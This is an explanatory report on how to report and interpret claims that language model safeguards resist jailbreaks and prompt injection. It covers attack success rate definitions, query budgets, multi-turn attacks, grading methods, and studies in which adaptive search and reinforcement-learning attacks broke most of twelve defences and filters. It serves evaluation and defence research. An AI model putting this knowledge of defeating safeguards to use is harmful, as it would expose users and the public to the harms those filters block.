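# Reporting standards for claims that language model safeguards are robust

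## What a robustness claim says and how to read one

Reports on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often contain sentences like these two, both invented for illustration:

"The model refused 99% of harmful requests."

"No universal jailbreak was found in N hours."

A robustness claim is a claim that a model's safeguards are robust. A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training that makes the model refuse, or a filter on what users type and what the model writes back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when people deliberately try to make the system act harmfully. Robustness claims are mostly about withstanding these deliberate attempts.

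Someone who reads only that the model refused 99% of harmful requests does not know whether the testers asked plainly or disguised what they wanted, whether they stopped after one refusal or asked the same thing a hundred times, or who decided which replies were refusals. The claim about N hours omits how many people were searching, how skilled they were, and whether they knew how the safeguards worked. It also omits how much a jailbreak had to unlock to count as universal, and what lesser jailbreaks the testers found.

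Published figures usually come with a little more detail than this. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model at release) gave an overall harmless response rate of 98.76% and explained that the tests assessed one response to each query, in English only. Readers can therefore tell that the figure doesn't measure what happens when a user repeats a query after a refusal.

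### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and refusals

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new one for each question. Testers choose how wide that range must be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least a set fraction of the requests in a domain. A tester who sets that fraction at 90% will report fewer universal jailbreaks than one who sets it at 50%, even with the same model and attackers.

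In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's intent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while prompt injections hurt particular users, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

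A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Whether a high rate is good depends on the requests. The tables in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 use "refusal rate" for benign questions, where lower is better, and "harmless rate" for harmful requests, where higher is better.

Neither number measures resistance to attack unless the test included attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight models the same set of hazardous prompts twice, once unmodified and once reworked with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues list genuine robustness as one possible explanation. Another is that the models refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it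 contained.

### What an attack success rate counts

For tests that do involve an attacker, the usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. The tester starts with a list of harmful goals, each of them something a safeguard ought to block. For each goal the attacker may collect up to K responses from the model. A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another model (papers often say "judge"), then decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. The ASR is the share of goals for which the grader marks at least one of up to K responses a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this as a formula, which for n goals comes to

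ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

where Sᵢ is 1 if any of the responses collected for goal i passes the grader, and 0 if none does.

Despite its name, an attack success rate (ASR) measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term misleading for this reason. Suppose a tester has 50 goals and collects 100 responses for each, and exactly one response per goal gets past the safeguards. Then 1% of the responses succeeded, but the ASR is 100%. If the tester had instead taken one response per goal, picked at random from the same 100, the expected ASR would have been 1%.

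Papers do not always specify which of these they use. According to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), a bare "ASR" usually refers to one attempt per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that definitions are frequently ambiguous and that the code published with a paper often omits the calculation.

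### The five conditions

K is one of several things a reader needs to know to interpret an ASR. The five most important conditions are what the attacker knew of the defence, how many queries the test allowed, how many turns it allowed, whether the attackers were people or programs, and how the results were graded. These form part of a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, know and can access, and what resources they have. In the MLCommons benchmark's short threat model, Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the text of a single prompt and has no access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or its internal workings.

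The attacker's **knowledge of the defence** can range from none, through a rough idea of the kind of safeguard in place, to its full design. At the bottom of the range is the static test, which replays a fixed set of prompts written before the defence and without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the design. This assumption is standard in security research, and they cite Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military cryptography for it.

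Reports should state both what the attacker knows about the safeguards and what access the attacker has to the model, because the two are easily confused. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: the attacker may have the weights and everything else inside the model, see output scores (how probable the model rates each possible next word), or see only the output text. An attacker who sees only text may well have read the paper that describes the filter, while someone who has downloaded the weights may not know that the company's hosted version has a second filter.

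**The query budget** is the largest number of requests the attacker may send to the target model for each harmful goal. It can be one, a few hundred, or unlimited. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many comparisons leave each attack method on its original search settings, so budgets can differ even when the test questions and grader are the same. In the benchmark Nguyen and colleagues ran, one method got a single response per goal while another could generate up to 25.

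The number of attempts reported with an ASR can also leave out the queries used to build the attack. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known automated attack that takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the target at each, to produce one short string of text. If the tester then tries the finished string once per goal and reports the result, the ASR is a one-attempt figure that doesn't count the 256,000 queries used to produce the string.

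A **turn** is one user message and the model's reply. A multi-turn attack spreads its request over several turns, so the attacker can use the model's earlier answers to lead up to the real request. Ten one-message conversations are ten attempts, while one conversation with ten user messages is a single attempt with ten turns. Both use ten queries, so a reader cannot tell from a ten-query budget which of them the tester allowed.

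Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 shows how much single-turn and multi-turn results can differ. On suicide and self-harm, with no system prompt, the model's single-turn harmless rate was 99.28%. In multi-turn conversations, where another Claude model played the user, it behaved appropriately throughout in 69% of cases, give or take 9 points. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, the rates were 100% and 90%. The difference between the single-turn and multi-turn rates isn't a meaningful measure, because the tests use different prompts and standards of success, and a conversation can fail at any point. But a reader who saw only the 99.28% would have a rather different picture of the model.

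**Human or automated attackers** come in several kinds. An automated attacker may be a simple script or a language model that rewrites its own failed prompts. Human attackers may be a handful of staff, a team of hired specialists or the entrants in an open contest, such as the one Nasr and colleagues ran with over 500 participants. Nasr and colleagues consider people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but large-scale human testing is expensive, and people vary a good deal in skill. The statement "Human red-teamers tested the model" (red-teaming is a systematic search for a system's weaknesses) is therefore of little use without their number, their experience and the time they had. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists red-teaming exercises, static evaluations and automated testing with AI as different types of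 evidence for a developer to gather.

**The grading method** decides what the word "success" means. Nguyen and colleagues used three automated graders and some checking by hand. Their keyword grader searched each response for stock phrases of refusal and counted a success for the attacker when it found none. Their second was a classifier, a small model trained on human preferences between answers, which gave each response a risk score. For the third they gave a language model the written criteria of an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. It decided whether the response refused, then rated how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer was, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and anything else scores

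(s + c − 2) / 8

with success above 0.5. An answer rated 3 on both scales lands on exactly 0.5 and fails. One more point on either scale makes it a success, so a good deal hangs on where the tester puts the line.

These graders measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 responses to requests that the attack had translated into less common languages, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains neither a refusal nor any help, so a refusal rate and an ASR need not add up to 100%.

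### How attempts add up

Query budgets deserve some arithmetic, because small chances add up quickly. Suppose each attempt at a harmful goal succeeds with probability p, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Each fails with probability 1 − p, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and so

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

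If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after one attempt, 10% after ten and 63% after a hundred. On these assumptions, the model that "refused 99% of harmful requests" would comply at least once with most of them if each were repeated a hundred times.

Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Some requests are much easier to get through than others, and this can change the answer completely. Here are three imaginary models, each of which fails on 1% of requests when the tester asks once:

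| How the 1% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Half the requests succeed 2% of the time, half never | 1% | 9% | 43% |
| One request in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A one-attempt figure does not distinguish these models. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real models when they increased the randomness of output from two chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The share of goals met in a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings, while the share met at least once in 49 attempts rose. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* addresses this by treating p as unknown and letting it vary across requests.

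If an attacker learns from each failure, however, the tenth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first, and the true curve may rise faster than the formula's.

Developers have published some prompt-injection results for several attempt budgets, and in these the formula for independent attempts overestimates the success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have been 38% at ten and more than 99% at a hundred. For Claude Opus 5, on a benchmark quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the rate rose from 0.2% at one attempt to 2.0% within 15, where the formula gives about 3%. VentureBeat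 gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when independent attempts would have made success nearly certain. Some test cases were probably much harder than others, though attempts that resemble one another would produce the same pattern. In either case, evaluators have to measure and report the rate at a hundred attempts, because nobody can calculate it from the rate at one.

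### Four views of what a report should contain

Nasr and colleagues hold that only tests against a strong attacker who adapts to the defence can support a claim of robustness. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that reports must state the underlying quantity, or estimand, that a success rate estimates before anyone compares it with another. A third group wants reports to give the severity of what the attacker obtained and the effort it took, whether in hours spent looking for a universal jailbreak or, as in *AI Security Leaderboard*, in dollars. Others would limit disclosure or doubt its value. Maple and colleagues keep their own set of attacks secret so that developers cannot tune their models to it and attackers cannot borrow from it.

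The four views differ on how much the five conditions change a published figure, how much developers, benchmark creators and outside evaluators already disclose, and what anyone can disclose without helping attackers.

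## The view that only a strong adaptive attacker can support a robustness claim

Security researchers believe a robustness claim only if the evaluator assumed that the attacker knows how the safeguards work, set no artificial cap on the attacker's effort, and tried as hard as possible to break the defence. A failed attempt is evidence that the defence is robust, but not proof. Nasr and colleagues write that an empirical evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

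The view grew out of work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples, and others have broken most of these defences, often quickly.

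### Why a low success rate proves little

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition of robustness in terms of the worst that an attacker can do. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker may submit any image x′ that differs from x by less than some small amount ε. The evaluator wants to know

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) < ε

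Here f(x′) is the classifier's output, L is the loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse), D measures how far apart two images are, and E is the average over images.

Average performance on ordinary images is easy to estimate, because a tester can average the results from a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case, however. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random cases has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker doesn't choose cases at random.

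In practice, evaluators run an attack and take the worst x′ it finds, which may be far from the worst that exists. Likewise, the ASR that one attacker achieves against a language model is a lower bound on what the best attacker within the threat model could achieve. An ASR of 95% therefore shows that a defence is weak, provided the grader is right, but an ASR of 1% may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point to the same asymmetry when they note that a defender has to rule out every attack because an attacker needs only one that works.

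### Image defences that looked strong

Most strong attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest. The attack takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven interfered with the gradient, on purpose or by accident. These defences looked robust because the usual attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. The researchers then worked around the interference and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

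The original evaluations did not test strong enough attacks. One team let the attack take only a single step, and an iterative attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Another team dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

The two defences that withstood adaptive attacks both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy under attack. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still survives adaptive tests, but it scales poorly to larger models, does not carry over from one threat model to another and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

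The rule against capping an attacker's effort also comes from this period. Athalye and colleagues argued that a defence is not more robust just because finding an adversarial example against it takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini wrote in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that no reasonable threat model lets an attacker compute 10 or 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000.

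The rule concerns computation and allows limits on access. Carlini and colleagues say that a threat model may limit the number of queries. A 50-query limit is therefore part of the threat model if the service cuts users off after 50 queries, but it is an artificial cap if a researcher stopped there because the experiment was getting expensive.

Athalye and colleagues add that an attack is adaptive only if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete. If the developer then changes the defence, the evaluation needs a new adaptive attack. By this standard, a company that red-teams a model and then adds a filter has not yet adaptively evaluated the product it releases.

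### The 2019 checklist and the five conditions

Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist for authors and reviewers that begins with a precise threat model. They argue that without one, either no experiment could contradict the robustness claim or any experiment could. People who attack a published defence have to respect its threat model too. An attack that makes larger changes to an image than the threat model allows may be useful research, but it doesn't break the defence.

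Carlini and colleagues allow one small exception to the rule that the attacker knows the whole design. The defender may keep a secret that works like a cryptographic key, meaning that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness generated anew for each input qualifies, but a hidden instruction that an attacker can get the model to repeat presumably would not.

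Here is how the items of the checklist line up with the five conditions:

| Condition | What the 2019 checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | A threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works; attacks on the whole defence, end to end |
| Query budget | The number of iterations and all other attack settings; a plot of success against iterations; a check that doubling the iterations does not raise success |
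| Turns | Nothing |
| Human or automated attackers | Nothing on who attacks; a varied set of attacks, each adapted to the defence |
| Grading method | Whether the attacker wants any wrong label or a particular one; success counted per image, over all attacks; accuracy on unaltered images |

The checklist has these gaps because it deals with classifiers. A classifier takes one image and returns one label, so there are no turns to count. The attackers were programs because programs were better than people at attacking classifiers. Grading was simple because a label is either right or wrong. An author who followed the checklist exactly for a chatbot would leave out much of what a reader needs.

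More evaluations should use the doubling check. Any budget is somewhat arbitrary, but if going from 1,000 iterations to 2,000 doesn't raise the attack success rate, the budget probably isn't what limits the attacker. Some published prompt-injection success rates still climb steeply between ten attempts and a hundred, which suggests that a larger budget would have raised them further.

The checklist also includes releasing the code and trained models and running some sanity checks. The attack's success rate should rise as it is allowed to change the image more, and reach 100% when there is no limit. An adaptive attack should do better than any other. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is a fault in the attack.

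Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as a test to pass. They say its items are neither necessary nor sufficient, since they expect some useless defences would satisfy all of them and note that some of the strongest known defences do not. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) objects that the procedure relies mainly on human experience, leaving doubt about whether its results represent a model's true robustness. That objection seems fair, though every shortcut had failed in the field the paper covers.

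### Adaptive attacks that were not adaptive enough

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defence papers reporting tests against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences again. All thirteen fell well short of their claimed accuracy, and most did no better than a model without the defence.

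The new attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools. The original evaluations often lacked thought about the particular defence. Researchers commonly took an attack that had been adaptive against some earlier defence and ran it unchanged against their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences.

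A reporting standard needs more than a yes-or-no box for adaptive attacks, because almost all of these papers would have qualified for a yes. Readers need to know what the attackers changed in response to the defence and which of their attempts failed. Tramèr and colleagues report their own work in this detail, from the first reading of each paper to the final attack.

They also contacted the developers of every defence before submitting the paper. All but one group replied, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked. Some developers in the 2018 study had made narrower points. One group said that its method for detecting adversarial examples was never meant as a defence. Another suggested that its defence might be stronger against an attacker who did not fully know one of its steps. The second reply amounts to a different threat model, which the original paper could have stated.

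### From images to language models

Robustness is harder to test in language models than in image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that an attacker on an image classifier had a precise goal and a bounded set of allowed changes, while an attacker on a chatbot may type anything, and whether the answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. Gradient methods work less well on text, and people still find worse failures than automated attacks do. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, so a second team may not be able to test the same system as the first.

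Nasr and colleagues say that most papers on language model defences either rely on static tests or run a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. They consider this worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier.

Their own study, published in October 2025 by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, took twelve defences and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work. They drew on four families of attack:

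- **Gradient methods**, which they adapted from image research and found unreliable on text.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which a language model proposes attacks, receives a score for each and is trained on the scores.
- **Search**, in which a language model repeatedly revises the most promising attempts so far.
- **Human red-teaming**, through the open contest with more than 500 participants.

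### Results against twelve defences

Three of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks parts of the text with special symbols so that the model can tell the user's task from untrusted material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both are meant to stop prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with static attacks, but their search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The third defence, RPO, adds an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, and a reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

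Training the model on known attacks did not help much more. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but a search-based attack raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers (a jailbreak defence) and StruQ (a prompt-injection defence).

Four more defences are filters, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. The search attack had a success rate above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor. PIGuard did best of the twelve defences, with an attack success rate of 71%.

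The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tests incoming text with a hidden key. Nasr and colleagues evaded it and still made the model perform a task of their choosing with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Search had a 76% success rate against MELON with no knowledge of the defence, and 95% when the attacker had the paper and the implementation. This 19-point gap is one of the few direct measurements of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker.

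The headline figures hide a good deal of variation between models. An appendix gives results for the AgentDojo defences on several base models, two of which are shown here:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
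| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeds, even without a defence. Anyone who tested a new defence on that model with that attack could report an attack success rate of 0% whether or not the defence worked. This is probably the paper's best argument against static tests.

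Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The same columns show that this is about right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini the search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. They predict that a larger budget, with several independent runs, would raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini as well, and they may be right.

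PIGuard was relatively successful, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks that much legitimate work will stop some attacks by accident, which is why the 2019 checklist includes reporting performance on unaltered inputs.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared the contest with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both covered, each a pairing of a defence with a model. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

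This comparison is between many people and a single run of a program. Usually fewer than 500 people attempted any one scenario, but that still gives many independent attempts, and the authors expect the search attack to gain a lot from restarts because its results vary widely from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The results support using both kinds of attacker, but they don't show that a typical skilled person beats the program.

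Measuring success per submission gives a different result again. For one PromptGuard challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 23.8% with it. The filter probably did not help the attackers. Contestants scored more points for shorter attacks, so people who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting variations, and different people entered different challenges. The success rate per submission in an open contest is weak evidence about the defence unless the report also includes who submitted what, and how often.

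### Does the study disclose its own conditions?

Mostly it does, although a reader has to collect the details from several appendices.

The human contestants had much less information than the automated attackers. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, and the search attacker had access to the filters' confidence scores. The organisers hid the models' names from the contestants and did not tell them that defences might be in place. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence, so their contest falls short of their own advice. The result is more striking because the contestants won without those details.

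The **query budget** for search is clearly stated as 800 queries. In successful scenarios, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. For reinforcement learning, the appendix gives 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample. That makes 160 queries per sample if the training consisted only of those sessions, but the description leaves this unclear. The contest had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, but the paper gives no limit on submissions.

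The paper doesn't specify how many turns each attack involves. In the AgentDojo tests, the attacker plants one piece of text and the model can then take any number of steps. In the jailbreak tests, the attacker appears to send one message at a time. Readers can work this out, but a sentence on it would have been useful, especially for jailbreaks, because a multi-turn attacker might have done even better.

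The paper makes the kinds of **attacker** clear, but it describes the contestants' skill only as ranging from high to inexperienced. **Grading** differs across the study. AgentDojo checks automatically whether the model carried out the planted instruction, while human judges settled appeals in the contest. Contest attacks scored only if the model also completed the user's own task, which was a stricter rule than the one for automated attacks. The paper reports accuracy for Data Sentinel rather than ASR. The researchers say they checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

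The twelve results differ in too many ways to form a ranking. Nasr and colleagues note that they followed each original paper's procedure, so the figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. PIGuard's 71% and Circuit Breakers' 100%, for example, come from different attacks on different tasks. This hardly matters for the paper's purpose, which is only to show that each defence can fail badly. But a buyer choosing between two filters needs comparable figures, and demanding the strongest possible attack on each won't provide them, because nobody can show that the two attacks were equally strong.

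### The objection that real attackers have limits

Evaluators who follow the 2019 checklist imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time the best attack requires. Most people who misuse a commercial chatbot are far less persistent, so a defence that such an adversary breaks might still stop nearly everyone else.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, where an attack may need more computing power than anyone has. But they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours.

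The objection that strong attacks require unlimited effort is much weaker when an attack succeeds after a median of 13 queries, although that median leaves out the scenarios in which the attack never succeeded. But ordinary attackers would lack the necessary tools and access. The reinforcement-learning attacker was built on a proprietary model with no safety training, and the provider of a hosted filter need not reveal its confidence scores.

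Nasr and colleagues also concede that filters can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and they call filters a useful but limited part of a larger defence. Rando and colleagues report that other researchers hold a related view, that a complex system of defences may be secure enough if it usually works. They suggest that papers say whether they are studying a real-world security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge them accordingly.

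That distinction settles part of the dispute. If a paper claims that a technique makes models robust, one successful low-effort attack is enough to refute it, whoever found the attack. If a company claims that few of its users will get past its safeguards, a test with realistic attackers is more informative, and a test with the strongest attack anyone can devise may greatly overstate how many users will succeed. The company still needs to state what limits it assumes attackers have, and its claim no longer holds once those limits no longer apply, for example when someone publishes a working attack that others can copy.

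Asking authors to attack their own work also has a practical problem, because they have an interest in failing. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-examined earlier defences. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, and to release code that makes it easy for others to try. At least two main contributors to Nasr and colleagues' paper had written about defences it attacks: Sander Schulhoff wrote the description of Prompt Sandwiching that it cites, and Chawin Sitawarin co-authored StruQ.

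### Defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues did not test "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, in which the model decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text cannot change the plan. They left these systems out because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios, and added that such defences suit only some tasks and make the model less useful. The omission is reasonable, but it means the paper's twelve failures are not evidence about the designs most likely to have withstood the attacks.

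An out-of-band defence is a layer outside the model that checks each action against a policy and blocks any action the policy forbids, even if an attacker has manipulated the model into attempting it. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues argue that developers have tested these defences mainly on static benchmarks, and that the field is therefore about where it was with earlier defences just before attackers broke them.

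Their protocol specifies an attacker who controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows the system and its policy, and can keep revising the attack, but cannot change the model's weights or the enforcement layer. The attacker should try several routes, including optimised text, false claims about where data came from, and attempts to get the user to approve a harmful action. Besides the attack success rate, evaluators should report how many ordinary tasks the system still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the checking slows it down. The last three measures matter because a system that does very little can appear very secure.

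Narisetty and colleagues then tried the protocol on Progent, an open-source defence of this kind. They used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and three groups of AgentDojo tasks, and ran everything three times. The attack success rates were:

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
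| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack. However, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%, and the system needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The workspace tasks do not help the comparison, because the small model did not follow the planted instructions there even without a defence.

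The adaptive column is much weaker evidence. The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which fails the 2019 checklist's sanity check. Narisetty and colleagues offer a likely reason: adapting the attack to get past the policy made it less persuasive to the model itself. They acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Although their attacker had the required knowledge of the defence, they put in far less than the required effort, using a single handwritten template when their own protocol calls for several kinds of attack and for optimisation.

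Progent's developers had already run their own adaptive tests on a stronger model, GPT-4o, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The new figures fall in the same range, which is somewhat reassuring. But the paper reporting them is not peer-reviewed, and its authors work for a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle. They name two attacks that nobody has yet run in their setting, one optimised with full access to the model and one that reaches its goal using only actions the policy already permits.

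## The view that a success rate must state what it measures

Even a strong, well-adapted attack can produce an attack success rate (ASR) that nobody should compare with another team's. In a position paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two ASRs support the claim that one model is safer than another, or that one jailbreak works better than another. Their earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), advised against comparing ASRs across time, settings or systems in general. The later paper is milder and gives conditions under which a comparison is sound.

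Suppose a new jailbreak achieves 65% of a tester's goals and an old one achieves 40%. Saying that the new jailbreak is better makes a claim about goals the tester never tried. Similarly, when 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on an old one are alive after three years, medical researchers treat the percentages as estimates of survival in the wider population of patients. They would reject a comparison of two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak papers often compare success rates that likewise measure different things.

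A figure's estimand is the quantity it is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of ASRs is meaningful if the estimands are comparable and bear on the claim, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each ASR is a valid measurement of its estimand. Confidence intervals don't help with either requirement, because they only allow for chance variation in the sample.

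### A threat model with probabilities in it

To define an estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- **A success criterion**, s, which decides whether a given response to a given request is something the safeguards should have prevented. This is an ideal rule, such as an expert's reading of the company's policy, and the grader only approximates it.
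- **A distribution of goals**, D, which specifies the harmful requests of interest and how much weight each one gets.
- **Conditions**, C, which cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

The estimand is then the probability α that an attack under conditions C succeeds according to s on a goal drawn from D. An actual test replaces D with a finite list of requests and s with a grader, and both substitutions can introduce error. Harmfulness is hard to define, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that judgements of the same content can differ between languages and cultures.

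Four of the five conditions belong to C. The grading method does not, because it concerns s and how closely the grader follows it. A report could disclose all five and still leave its estimand undefined, because they don't include the distribution of goals. The report also needs to state the target model's settings, such as its system prompt.

This framework is compatible with the demand for a strong adaptive attacker, because Chouldechova and colleagues want authors to write C down, whatever it is, and security researchers want C to describe a very capable attacker. The 2019 formula for image classifiers, which averages the worst that an attacker can do to each image, defines an estimand, though nobody can measure it directly.

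### One set of results, several success rates

Here is an invented test with four goals and three jailbreak templates, each of them tried once per goal:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template X | success | success | fail | fail |
| Template Y | fail | success | success | fail |
| Template Z | fail | success | fail | fail |

Five of the twelve attempts succeeded, so the average ASR across templates is 42%. The best single template has an ASR of 50%. An attacker who tries all three templates achieves three of the four goals, or 75%. Every template succeeded on only one goal, goal 2, so the rate is 25% if a goal counts only when all three templates achieve it.

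Papers use "ASR" for all these kinds of quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues list six definitions from the jailbreak literature and find that even the more specific label "Top-1" has no fixed meaning. In one paper it means the share of goals on which at least one template worked (75% here), and in another it means the success rate of the best template (50%). *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as a success only if every one of k repeated attempts succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is.

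Definitions also differ on whether testers measure a jailbreak on the same requests they used to tune it. A jailbreak that does well on those requests may do worse on new ones.

### 89% against 31%

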